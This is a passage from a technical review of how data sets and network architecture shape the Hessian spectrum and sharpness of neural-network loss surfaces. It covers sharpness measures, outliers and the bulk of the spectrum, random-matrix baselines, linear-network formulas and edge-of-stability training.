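The volume of the low-loss region fails in a different way. The loss is below 0.005 where p lies between 0.9 and 1.1, which for a given w₁ is a strip of width 0.2/w₁. Between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10 the strip has an area of about 0.46, between 10 and 100 it has the same again, and so on for ever. Dinh and colleagues proved that every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, if neither layer's weights are all zero, has infinite volume in this sense, so the measure cannot rank them. (Local entropy, which comes up later, counts only volume at a given distance from a solution.)

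The objection applies only to treating sharpness as a property of the function the network computes. Sharpness still determines whether gradient descent can settle at a given setting of the weights.

One response is to measure each weight's movement relative to its own size, much as filter normalisation does for whole filters. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) studied a measure of this kind, adaptive sharpness, in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. For very small movements around a minimum, it depends on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with the entry in row j and column k multiplied by |wⱼ|·|wₖ|. At (α, 1/α), the diagonal entries become (1/α²)·α² = 1 and α²·(1/α²) = 1, and the off-diagonal ones stay at 1, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 for every α.

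With cross-entropy loss, adaptive sharpness can still shrink without any change in a classifier's predictions. Once the classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its outputs drives both the loss and the sharpness towards zero. Dividing the outputs by their spread across classes prevents this. Other invariant measures redefine the distance between weight settings, and *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis showing that invariance holds for any network once one states the distance measure and transforms it correctly.

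The other reply is to compare measurements only under matched conditions. Sagun and colleagues relied on relative values across networks that they measured in the same way. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared only models with the same architecture on the same training points, because changing either would change the loss surface. Their restriction is sensible for comparing solutions, but it rules out comparing data sets.

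### What a comparison between data sets requires

Some features of a data set, most obviously the scale of its inputs, change the eigenvalues without changing the task. Pixel values in photographs run from 0 to 255, and some programs rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. Without the rescaling, a, the mean of x², is 65,025 times larger, and the curvature of the single-weight network grows by the same factor. In the two-weight network, the sharpness at the balanced minimum is 2|b|, which grows only 255-fold. The size of the distortion therefore depends on the architecture, so no single correction factor works for every network.

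Label coding has a different effect. Recording a target in centimetres instead of metres multiplies b by 100, which raises the sharpness at the two-weight network's balanced minimum 100-fold but doesn't change the curvature of the single-weight model.

The number of classes can change the eigenvalues through the loss function. Suppose the loss is squared error averaged over K outputs, (1/K)·Σ(fₖ − yₖ)², and the last layer has a bias for each output. Changing a bias changes its output by the same amount, so the curvature along each bias is exactly 2/K. The sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue, is at least as large as the curvature in any direction, so it is at least 2/K everywhere on the surface. Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) proved this lower bound in *Flatland*. It is 0.2 for ten classes and 0.02 for a hundred, regardless of the images. Summing the squared errors instead of averaging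 them would raise the bound to 2 in both cases.

A fair comparison of curvature needs the same input scaling, label coding, loss formula and, where possible, number of classes. Ratios of Hessian eigenvalues cancel any constant factor multiplying the loss, but not differences in scale between input features. Cross-entropy curvature shrinks as a network grows confident, so it is safer to compare networks at equal training loss. The choice of examples used to compute the Hessian also matters. Papyan found that the training and test Hessians of the same networks differed clearly in magnitude.

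Keeping the inputs and changing only the labels, as in some of the experiments described earlier, avoids most of these problems. With squared error or cross-entropy, the Gauss-Newton term of the Hessian at given weights does not depend on the labels, so any difference in the Hessian must come from the residual term or from training having ended at different weights.

### Does flatness predict accuracy on new data?

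Flat minima are thought to generalise well because new data shift the loss surface slightly, and a small shift raises the loss only a little where the surface is flat. The evidence is mixed. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) cites an experiment in which steering networks away from flat solutions greatly delayed their success on new data. But when Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the adaptive sharpness of 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. Across their experiments, sharpness tracked training settings such as the learning rate better than it tracked accuracy. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that even for two-layer ReLU networks, whether flatness implies good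 generalisation depends on the data distribution and the architecture. In some cases it provably does, and in others some of the flattest solutions generalise badly.

To push flatness to its limit, Galli and colleagues (ICML 2026) trained several image networks on 5,000-image subsets, using the largest steps that would still let gradient descent converge. In some runs, sharpness fell to its floor of 2/K within about 100 steps, and accuracy stayed at the level of random guessing, with almost no gradient reaching the hidden layers. Keeping the step size below K held sharpness slightly above the floor, and runs that had failed now reached low training loss and better test accuracy. The flattest points were saddles with high loss, so low sharpness alone does not indicate a good solution. The result does not show whether flatter is better among networks that have all fitted their data, and Galli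 and colleagues say that larger experiments are needed to confirm the gains in test accuracy.

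## Which parts of the curvature come from the data and which from the architecture?

Most of the Hessian's eigenvalues in a trained classifier are close to zero, and researchers call these the bulk. A few, called the outliers, are much larger. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) proposed in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* that the outliers depend on the data and the bulk on the architecture. If this were exactly right, changing only the network would never affect the most sharply curved directions of the loss surface, and changing only the data would never affect the flat ones.

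### The first experiments

The evidence came from networks small enough for researchers to compute every eigenvalue. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun trained networks with one hidden layer on 1,000 MNIST digits and found that as they widened the layer, the extra eigenvalues piled up near zero. A year later, Sagun and colleagues compared networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units (7,960 to 55,660 weights) and found that the top end of the spectrum kept its shape. The count of flat directions given earlier explains part of the pile-up near zero. With ten outputs and 1,000 digits, the largest network has at least 45,660 zero eigenvalues in the Gauss-Newton term (the part of the Hessian built from first derivatives).

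The 2016 study replaced the digits with random patterns and kept the same network. The spectrum changed a great deal, both at the random starting weights and after training. Because the whole spectrum changed, the comparison shows that the data affect it, but not that they affect only the outliers.

Sagun and colleagues ran a simpler test on points in a plane, drawn from two round Gaussian clusters centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Networks with 18 to 434 weights all had two isolated eigenvalues. When the researchers widened the clusters enough to overlap, those two eigenvalues grew by far more than they varied across 5,000 random starts, although the weights stayed about the same size. Part of this growth may come from the cross-entropy loss, whose curvature is about 25 times larger when the network gives both classes equal probability than when it gives one class 99%. Overlapping clusters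 keep the network's predictions uncertain, which by itself raises the curvature.

In the best-known test, from 2017, Sagun and colleagues varied the number of classes. They drew points from k Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, with k = 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 30 units to identify each point's cluster. With ReLU units, the number of Hessian eigenvalues above a visible gap equalled the number of clusters.

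An appendix shows how far this depends on the way of counting. One rule looks for the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues and another for the largest ratio, while a third places a cutoff where the curve of ranked eigenvalues bends. These are the counts for training on all the examples at once:

| Clusters | ReLU, gap | ReLU, ratio | ReLU, cutoff | tanh, gap | tanh, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
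| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 21 | 21 | 3 | 4 |
| 50 | 50 | 51 | 49 | not reported | not reported |

With ReLU, nearly every outlier count is within two of the number of clusters. With tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, the counts are mostly unrelated to the number of clusters, and the appendix gives no cutoff. Both cases used the same kind of data, so here changing the architecture altered the outliers.

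The experiment also can't separate the effect of the number of classes in the data from the effect of the number of outputs in the network. A network that sorts points into k clusters needs k outputs, so each extra cluster added an output and 31 weights.

### How classes produce outliers

Papyan (2019) explains the outliers in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, starting from the fact that the Gauss-Newton term averages the outer products of a set of vectors without subtracting their mean. If the vectors share a common direction, that direction gets a large eigenvalue.

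Suppose a set of vectors has a mean of length 1, and their scatter around the mean has an average squared length of 1, spread evenly over 1,000 directions. In the vectors' second-moment matrix, the scatter adds 0.001 to the eigenvalue in each direction, while the mean adds 1 to a single eigenvalue. The spectrum then has one outlier at 1.001 and a bulk at 0.001, even though the mean and the scatter contribute equally to the sum of the eigenvalues.

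For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, identifies the vectors that make up the Gauss-Newton term as gradients of the loss under each possible label. For a photograph of a cat, these are the gradients computed as though its label were "cat", "dog", "ship", and so on through every class. The Gauss-Newton term sums the outer products of these gradients with themselves, each weighted by the probability that the network gives to that label, and averages the sums over all photographs.

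With C classes, the gradients fall into C² groups, one for each pair of true class and assumed label. In C of those groups the assumed label is the true one, and their average gradients are close to zero at the end of training. Averaging each of the others over photographs leaves C(C − 1) group averages. Averaging these over the wrong labels gives one average per class, and averaging the class averages gives a single overall mean. Each level of averaging contributes its own set of eigenvalues, listed here from the largest down:

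| Source of the curvature | Eigenvalues for C classes | Eigenvalues for C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The overall mean | 1 | 1 |
| Differences between class averages | C − 1 | 9 |
| Differences between assumed labels within a class | C(C − 1) | 90 |
| Differences between photographs in the same group | the rest | the bulk |

The second row has nine eigenvalues rather than ten because ten vectors measured from their own mean span at most nine directions. The same reasoning reduces the third row to 80, because each of the ten classes has nine group averages, which span at most eight directions around their mean. Papyan's measurement of the Gauss-Newton term also gave C² − 2C, or 80, so the 90 in the general pattern is approximate.

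Papyan tested these attributions by subtracting one component at a time and checking which feature of the spectrum disappeared. He used VGG11, an image network with 28 million weights, trained on 136 CIFAR-10 photographs per class. Subtracting the class averages removed the ten outliers, subtracting the differences between assumed labels removed a small separate group, and subtracting the differences between photographs removed the main bulk. The small group lay below the main bulk in this network, rather than above it as in the table. It did lie above the bulk in the last layer of a fully connected network trained on MNIST.

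The class averages also predict the size of the outliers, without any eigenvalue calculation on the full matrix. The 2019 work covered three data sets, three networks and 20 sample sizes, with 100 learning rates for each combination, for a total of 18,000 training runs. The ten largest eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton term stayed close to the predictions.

This is good evidence that the classes in the data cause the outliers at the end of training. Early in training on ImageNet, however, Papyan found that the gradients clustered by assumed label, regardless of what the photograph showed. They clustered by true class only later, from about the 10th pass through the data for one network and the 18th for another. Each assumed label corresponds to one of the network's outputs, so the outputs are enough to create groups of gradients before the network has learned much about the photographs.

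### What changes with more examples

Papyan also kept the VGG11 architecture fixed and varied the training data from 10 to 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs per class. At a given point in training, a larger sample brought the main bulk of the Gauss-Newton term closer to the small group of eigenvalues produced by the assumed labels, until the two could merge. Longer training on a fixed sample pushed them apart. The distance between the class outliers and the main bulk hardly changed in either case.

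The spectrum of the whole Hessian depended more on the stage of training. The Gauss-Newton term, which holds the outliers, grew while the training error was falling fast. It peaked at about the time the error began to fall slowly, then shrank until it was negligible beside the residual term, which is built from the network's second derivatives. How far the outliers stand out from the bulk therefore depends on when one measures them.

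The source of the bulk also differs between training and test examples. On training images, the bulk comes mostly from the residual term. On test images, the Gauss-Newton term has a bulk of comparable size and accounts for the upper end of the overall bulk. The weights are the same in both measurements, so the architecture alone can't explain the difference.

### What random matrices predict

Random matrix theory describes the eigenvalues of large random matrices, which gives a baseline for the spectrum without any structure in the data. Suppose the Gauss-Newton term were the average of the outer products of N pure-noise vectors with themselves, where each vector has M independent entries of variance 1. The expected matrix is the identity, whose eigenvalues are all 1, but for large M and N the non-zero eigenvalues of the actual matrix fill the range from (1 − √α)² to (1 + √α)², where α =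 M/N, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law. With as many weights as examples the range is 0 to 4, and with four times as many it is 1 to 9. The width of this range depends on both the architecture and the data, because α is the number of weights per example.

Sagun and colleagues cite a theorem that Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved in 2005. When all other directions have variance 1, a direction with variance v produces an outlier only if v is greater than 1 + √α, and the outlier appears at v·(1 + α/(v − 1)). If one direction has a true variance of 5, the outlier is at 6.25 for α = 1, where the bulk's edge is at 4, and at 10 for α = 4, where the edge is at 9. With enough added weights to raise α to 25, the edge is at 36 and there is no outlier, even though the data still have more variance in that direction.

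In the MNIST width experiment, the outliers stayed where they were as α rose from about 8 to 56. The theorem keeps the special variance fixed as weights are added, but in a real network the class averages probably grow along with the noise. The theorem also assumes independent entries, which real gradients don't have.

Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, built a random model closer to a real classifier. They found that the gradients of one output with respect to the weights point in similar directions for different inputs, while the gradients of different outputs are nearly perpendicular. This was true of fully connected and convolutional networks, with ReLU and with tanh, before and after training. Their model therefore treats each gradient as the sum of a random vector shared by all examples for that output and random noise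 specific to the example.

With 300 examples, ten classes and 1,000 weights, the model produced a bulk and nine outliers. There are nine because adding the same number to all ten outputs leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so that change adds no curvature. In real networks the gradients also depend somewhat on the class of the input, so a tenth outlier can appear.

The model assumes nothing about photographs or any particular architecture, so the usual number of outliers is not by itself evidence that a data set has special structure. But Fort and Ganguli put the similarity between gradients into the model by hand, choosing it to match real networks, where it was somewhat stronger among inputs of the same class. The model doesn't explain how this similarity arises.

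Random matrix models have described the bulk less well. According to Papyan, Pennington and Bahri assumed in 2017 that the Gauss-Newton term follows the Marchenko–Pastur law and the residual term a semicircle. When Papyan measured the residual term of VGG11 on MNIST, its spectrum was almost symmetric around zero, but its tail followed a power law, with the density of eigenvalues falling roughly as |λ|^(−2.7). Because a power law lacks the semicircle's sharp edge, it is harder to decide where the bulk ends and the outliers begin.

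*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) has since addressed one objection, that trained weights depend on the same examples used to compute the Hessian. It proves, for an idealised model, that this dependence leaves the bulk of the spectrum unchanged during gradient descent. The bulk follows a generalised Marchenko–Pastur law, and learning changes the spectrum only by making outliers emerge. The analysis is motivated by the expectation that a network learns the easy features of a task first, then the harder ones when new outliers appear.

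### How the data shape the bulk

A linear model shows that the bulk of the Hessian's eigenvalues can come from the data. With f(x) = w·x and squared error, the Hessian is the average of x·xᵀ over the examples, whatever the labels and weights. If one of 100 uncorrelated input features has a mean square of 10 and the other 99 have 0.01, the Hessian has one outlier at 10 and a bulk at 0.01. Rescaling the 99 small features moves the bulk without changing the outlier.

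Sagun and colleagues give a similar example with a single unit trained on a classification loss. When the inputs form one Gaussian cluster, the spectrum is a plain Marchenko–Pastur bulk. Adding a second cluster produces an outlier, at 92.7 for α = 0.02, 454.4 for α = 1 and 819.5 for α = 2. The unit has one weight per input feature, so α can't be attributed to the data or the architecture alone.

In a deeper network, the inputs affect the Hessian through the hidden layers. The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the activations entering the layer and the error signal backpropagated from the output. Both vary between photographs of the same class, and Papyan traced the main bulk of the Gauss-Newton term to this variation. A data set with more variation within its classes should therefore have a larger bulk at the same weights, unless the network filters that variation out.

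Depth controls much of that filtering. Papyan measured the activations in a fully connected network with eight layers of 2,048 units. In the early layers, the class averages were too weak to stand out from the variation within classes. In later layers, they emerged from the bulk one after another and became closer to perpendicular. The classes are already in the data, but it takes several layers to make them visible as outliers.

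For deep nonlinear networks, the evidence on how input covariance affects the bulk is still indirect. A clean test would keep the class averages and labels fixed, change only the covariance within the classes, and measure the bulk of the same network.

### A formula for the largest outlier

*How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) gives a formula for the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a linear network in terms of the data and the depth. The formula covers any number of layers, any widths and any number of classes. It assumes squared error and replaces the Hessian with its Gauss-Newton term, an approximation that becomes accurate as the loss falls.

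The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the inputs are whitened, meaning rotated and rescaled so that they vary equally in every direction and no two features are correlated. There must also be at least as many examples as features. The second is that the layers are balanced, meaning that neighbouring layers stretch their inputs by the same factors along matching directions, like two equal weights in the two-weight network. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that whitening is unrealistic for photographs. Balance is easier to defend, because training tends to preserve or increase it, as in the two-weight network, and weight decay also pushes the layers towards it.

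For two layers, the eigenvalues are sums. Each one is the variance of the inputs multiplied by the squared stretch factor of a direction in the first layer plus that of a direction in the second. The two-weight network has one direction per layer, so this gives a·(w₁² + w₂²), the sharpness found earlier. For L balanced layers that fit the labels exactly, the sharpness is

λ_max = L · (‖X‖²/n)^(1/L) · (‖Y‖²/n)^(1 − 1/L)

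X is the table of inputs and Y the table of labels, each with one row per example, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a table stretches any vector. ‖X‖²/n is therefore the largest mean square of the inputs in any direction, and ‖Y‖²/n is the same for the labels. If the network cannot fit the labels exactly, the formula is an upper limit.

In classification, each row of Y has a 1 in the column of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. ‖Y‖²/n is then the share of examples in the largest class, so an unbalanced data set leads to a sharper solution. With four layers and inputs of variance 1, the limit is 4·s^(3/4), where s is that share. This gives 0.71 for ten equal classes and 2.38 when one class makes up half the examples.

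The architecture enters through the number of layers, L, and its effect depends on the data, as it does in the formula of Ghosh and colleagues. Adding layers lowers the sharpness while L is below the logarithm of the ratio of ‖X‖² to ‖Y‖², and raises it beyond that. With an input variance of 100 and ten equal classes, the ratio is 1,000 and its logarithm is about 6.9. The sharpness is then 6.3 with two layers, 2.2 with four, 1.9 with seven and 2.0 with ten. Under this formula, the number of examples does not affect the sharpness if the typical size of the inputs and labels stays the same, but other measurements conflict with this prediction.

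Singh and colleagues checked the formula on 5,000 images each from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, after whitening them. They trained a four-layer linear network 64 units wide and raised the share of one class step by step. The sharpness of the trained networks followed the prediction. They then dropped the assumptions one at a time:

- Starting from ordinary random weights instead of balanced ones made little difference, and sharpness still rose with the share of the largest class.
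- Adding tanh units changed the values slightly but kept the trend. (The figure's caption describes this run as unbalanced at the start, while the appendix says that it was balanced, so it may or may not have dropped two assumptions at once.)
- Using the raw images instead of whitened ones broke the prediction. Sharpness no longer varied consistently with the share of the largest class.

The label formula describes a real effect, but the geometry of ordinary images can overwhelm it. This failure matters most for practice, because people usually train on inputs that are not whitened.

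### Outliers from depth

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, also challenge the slogan. They remove every imbalance from the data and check whether large eigenvalues still separate from small ones. To do this, they whiten the inputs and make the network learn r input-output patterns of equal strength, so neither the inputs nor the labels favour any pattern. The network is again linear, with balanced layers and squared error.

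They prove that the non-zero eigenvalues still split into two clusters, and that the upper cluster is L times as high as the lower one when all the patterns start at equal strength. The ratio reflects how many layers can make a small change to the network's overall function that causes it to respond to a given input pattern with a given output pattern. If the network has already learned both patterns, each of the L layers can make the change, and their contributions to the curvature add up. If it has learned only the output pattern, only the first layer can make the change, and if it has learned only the input pattern, only the last layer can. If it has learned neither, no layer can, and the curvature is zero.

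The main simulation used a three-layer network with 10 inputs, 16 outputs and hidden widths of 20, and four patterns to learn. Of the 920 eigenvalues, 16 formed the upper cluster, 72 formed the lower one, and the rest were zero. The upper eigenvalues were about three times as large as the lower ones. This ratio stayed close to the number of layers, L, for networks of two to seven layers, and also with a tanh function after each layer.

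The title overstates the result. Depth sets the height of the upper cluster, but the data determine how many eigenvalues it contains, which is r² for r patterns. The lower cluster is not the bulk in Sagun and colleagues' sense, because most of the eigenvalues here are zero and belong to neither cluster. A ratio of 3 to 7 is also modest. Deng and colleagues accept that unbalanced data can separate the eigenvalues too, and argue only that imbalance isn't necessary for the separation.

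The count of r² is another sign that the number of classes doesn't fix the number of outliers. For a linear network that fits ten equal classes exactly from whitened inputs, the theory of Singh and colleagues predicts 100 equal top eigenvalues, one for each pair of class and output. Papyan found ten outliers in image classifiers trained with cross-entropy on unwhitened photographs.

How much depth increases the sharpness also depends on the input data. Singh and colleagues prove that, for given weights and a given largest input variance, the sharpness of a balanced network with L layers lies between some value and L times that value. With whitened inputs, every layer adds its curvature in the same direction, and the sharpness reaches the upper limit. Raw images vary most in directions that may have little to do with the labels, such as overall brightness. The first layer receives that variation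 at full strength, but later layers receive only what the weights let through, so the layers' contributions do not add up in the same way. In experiments on the original, unwhitened image data sets, the sharpness was close to the lower limit, but the networks had two layers, so the limits differed only by a factor of two.

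## Why do some data sets push training into sharper regions than others?

The linear-network formulas give the sharpness of the solution, where training ends. Training usually starts in a much flatter region, and the sharpness rises during training. How far it rises depends on the data, and this matters because gradient descent becomes unstable once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

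### The limit set by the learning rate

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the limit with a bowl whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. At a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies the displacement from the bottom along the steep direction by −0.8, so the swings shrink. At 0.11, the factor is −1.2 and the swings grow. The shallow direction converges in both cases, so a single steep direction is enough to make training diverge.

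Unlike the curvature of a quadratic bowl, the curvature of a neural network's loss changes as the weights move, so a learning rate that works at the start of training can fail later. Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all the images for every gradient. With squared error and a learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness dipped briefly and then rose until the network got 99% of the images right, without ever reaching the limit of 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

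Cohen and colleagues then raised the learning rate to 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. The sharpness rose to 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction by growing amounts, as they would in the bowl. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. From then on, the sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss fell over the long run despite many short rises. This regime is called the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit of 300.

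For a VGG network on all of CIFAR-10, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6 along gradient flow, the path that gradient descent would follow with infinitely small steps. To stay under the stability limit (2 divided by the learning rate) all the way, gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, whose limit is only 12.5, it finished in 329 steps.

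With cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually drops again near the end of training as the network grows confident, so researchers often measure sharpening by the peak along the training path instead of the final value.

### Why the swings stop growing

The explanation needs one more term than the usual analysis of a bowl. Suppose the weights have swung a distance x away from a midpoint along the steepest direction u, where the sharpness is S. The gradient there is approximately

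(gradient at the midpoint) + x·S·u + ½x²·(gradient of S)

The middle term causes the swinging, and it changes sign with x, so it cancels out over a full swing. The last term contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides. Every step therefore also moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the sharpness, and bigger swings move them further. Once the sharpness falls below 2/η, the swings die down, progressive sharpening resumes, and the cycle repeats.

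*Self-Stabilization* (2022) worked out this mechanism for a single steep direction. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen, Damian and colleagues extended it to any number of steep directions by following the time-averaged path instead of each swing. This averaged path, called the central flow, moves downhill on the loss but leaves out any movement that would take the sharpness past 2/η. It tracked real training closely for several kinds of network, though less closely at large learning rates, and errors were more common with cross-entropy than with squared error. On this account, the learning rate sets both the speed of training and a ceiling on how sharp a region it can enter.

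*Self-Stabilization* assumes progressive sharpening, and the central-flow work also doesn't explain why sharpness rises. The data set affects how far it rises. If the sharpness along the gradient flow path never reaches 2/η, training doesn't reach the edge of stability, so it is useful to ask how high the sharpness would climb on a given data set if the learning rate didn't limit it.

### Size, depth, width and batch size

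Cohen and colleagues measured this in 2021 by running gradient flow on fully connected tanh networks and changing one thing at a time. Sharpness rose more on larger subsets of CIFAR-10, with four hidden layers than with one, and in narrow networks (32 units per layer) than in wide ones (1,024). On small or easy data sets, or with shallow or wide networks, it sometimes rose too little to reach the stability limit for an ordinary learning rate.

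The width result is the least certain. It came from networks trained with cross-entropy, and Yoo, Song and Yun (2025) found no clear trend with width when they used squared error in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*. They did reproduce the effects of data-set size and depth.

Small random batches also keep training in flatter regions, and the learning rate alone no longer predicts where the sharpness settles. The size of this effect depends on the network. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports runs with the stability limit at 200. In a fully connected tanh network, the sharpness levelled off at 207.8 with the full data set, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network trained with squared error, the same reduction in batch size lowered the sharpness much more, from about 202 to 131.

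### A number for the difficulty of a data set

Yoo and colleagues looked for a property of the data that predicts how far the sharpness will climb. They studied a linear network with just one neuron in each hidden layer. For an input x and D layers it computes

f(x) = (u·x) · v₁ · v₂ ⋯ v_(D−1)

where u is a list of weights, one per input feature, and each v is a single number. The network can only compute linear functions of x, but its loss surface shows progressive sharpening and an edge of stability, and more data and more layers both increase the sharpening, as in larger networks.

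Their measure of difficulty starts from the table of inputs, with one row per example. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from the largest down, say how strongly the inputs vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Each direction has a matching pattern across the examples, namely how far along it each example lies. The number dᵢ says how much of the i-th pattern the labels contain. The difficulty is

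Q = d₁²/σ₁² + d₂²/σ₂² + …

A linear model needs a coefficient of dᵢ/σᵢ along direction i to fit that part of the labels, so Q is the squared norm of the smallest coefficient vector that fits all the labels. Q is large when the labels depend on a feature that barely varies across the inputs. Telling cats from dogs might be an example, if the photographs differ mostly in brightness.

With two layers of equal size (in the sense of the balanced minimum described earlier), N examples and squared error, Yoo and colleagues proved that the sharpness S at a solution lies between two bounds:

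(1/N)·(σ₁²·√Q + d₁²/√Q) ≤ S ≤ (1/N)·(σ₁²·√Q + (d₁² + d₂² + …)/√Q)

For D balanced layers, the first term becomes σ₁²·Q^(1 − 1/D), and the second is multiplied by D − 1 and divided by Q^(1/D) instead of √Q. Gradient flow keeps balanced layers balanced, so the bounds at the end of training can be computed from the data alone.

### Two label sets for the same inputs

A data set of two examples is enough to show how this works. Let the inputs be (4, 0) and (0, 1), so the singular values are 4 and 1, and let the network be f(x) = (u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)·v. Because each input lies along a different axis, the dᵢ are the two labels.

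If the first example has label 2 and the second has label 0, then Q = 4/16 = 0.25 and both bounds equal ½·(16·0.5 + 4/0.5) = 8, so the sharpness is exactly 8. Swapping the labels gives Q = 4/1 = 4 and bounds of 16 and 17. Computing the Hessian directly gives a sharpness of 16.

Both cases have the same inputs and label sizes, but the sharpness doubles because the second label set depends on the small input. To turn an input of 1 into an output of 2, the balanced network needs v² = 2, whereas the first label set needs only v² = 0.5. But v also multiplies the large input. With the second label set, the output should not depend on the large input, so u₁ should be zero, and any error in it adds 4v²u₁² to the loss. The curvature along u₁, the steepest direction, is therefore 8v², or 16.

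The hard label set starts with lower sharpness than the easy one but ends with higher sharpness. With all weights at zero, the sharpness is 4 for the easy set and 1 for the hard set. Gradient flow from a small balanced start would raise the sharpness from about 4 to 8 for the easy set and from about 1 to 16 for the hard set.

With a learning rate of 0.2, the sharpness limit is 10. Training reaches this limit on the second data set but not on the first, so on the second, gradient descent can't settle at the balanced solution. It can settle only where 8v² is at most 10, which requires v² ≤ 1.25 and a larger u₂ to compensate. Oscillation pushes training in that direction because, as u₁ jumps between positive and negative values, the term 4v²u₁² pulls v down whatever the sign of u₁. This is the simplest form of the ½x² term from the previous argument. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit would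 be 20, and training would not reach the edge of stability on either data set.

### Tests on images and speech

Yoo and colleagues computed Q for pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, from SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and from a collection of spoken commands. These are the averages:

| Examples | CIFAR-10, cat or dog | SVHN, 3 or 5 | Speech, "yes" or "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 1.16 | 0.26 |
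| 300 | 1.70 | 21.13 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 44.44 | 859.4 | 26.34 |

Q grows because each new example adds a condition that the coefficients have to meet, and adding a condition can never make the shortest solution shorter. As long as a linear model can still fit every label, Q can only stay the same or rise.

On CIFAR-10, the first term of the bounds is so much larger than the rest that Yoo and colleagues use it alone as their prediction. For two layers, it is 365 with 100 examples and 5,243 with 1,000. Dividing each by √Q gives roughly 780 in both cases, so almost all of the growth comes from the difficulty, Q, and hardly any from the scale of the inputs. Adding layers raises the prediction when Q is above 1 and lowers it when Q is below 1. Going from two layers to five lowers it from 365 to 231 with 100 examples, and raises it from 5,243 to 16,391 with 1,000.

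They then trained fully connected networks, with many units per layer and standard random starting weights, on 50 random subsets for each setting. The correlation between predicted and measured sharpness was 0.99 for a five-layer linear network on 300 CIFAR-10 images and 0.81 for a four-layer tanh network on 100 SVHN images. The effect of depth also changed direction between 100 and 300 examples, as the theory predicts. The predicted values were on a different scale from the measured ones, so the formula is better for ranking data sets than for estimating the actual sharpness. The tests covered only two-class problems and fully connected networks, not larger settings such as a ResNet trained on all ten classes.

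The same model may also explain the effect of batch size. The difference between the squared size of u and v² stays constant under gradient flow, but gradient descent with finite steps can increase it, and a larger difference generally means a flatter solution. Yoo and colleagues proved that, under conditions that held throughout their runs, random batches increase it further. The extra increase per step is proportional to η² and to (N − B)/(B·(N − 1)) for batches of B from N examples. With 1,000 examples, the second factor is 19 times larger for batches of 50 than for batches of 500. The theorem covers only one step from a given point, so it makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that training with smaller batches ends at a flatter solution.

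### Small groups of examples that pull in opposite directions

Q describes a data set as a whole. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) looked at individual examples. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, recorded the loss on every image, and picked out the images whose loss rose or fell most in a single step. These images fell into pairs of groups that shared a strong feature but had different labels. One pair was planes and other things, both against a blue sky. Another was cars and trucks, which both have wheels and headlights.

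Early in training, the network has no better feature than the sky for classifying pictures with sky in them, so it compromises by giving "plane" a probability close to the share of those pictures that are planes. As training continues, it amplifies its signals to pick up subtler features, which also amplifies the sky. A small change to the weights that handle sky then changes the output for both the planes and the other sky pictures at once, helping one group and hurting the other, so the curvature is high. At the edge of stability, the losses on the two groups rose and fell in alternation, by growing amounts, until the overall loss spiked. The average loss hardly shows the swings before the spike because the two groups are a small part of the data.

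They also proved a version of this for a two-layer linear network. In their model, a few examples carry a large feature that is equally often positive and negative and has no linear relation to the label. Let α be the mean square of that feature along its main direction, and ‖β‖ the strength of the ordinary signal the network has to learn. If α is large enough, the sharpness first falls, as the network stops using the feature, and then climbs to at least ⅝·α·‖β‖. Yoo and colleagues' σ₁²/N is about α here and their √Q is about ‖β‖, so their result gives a sharpness of about α·‖β‖ at the balanced solution, which is consistent with this bound. In both results, the curvature comes from a large input that the network should ignore, multiplied by the amplification it needs for everything else.

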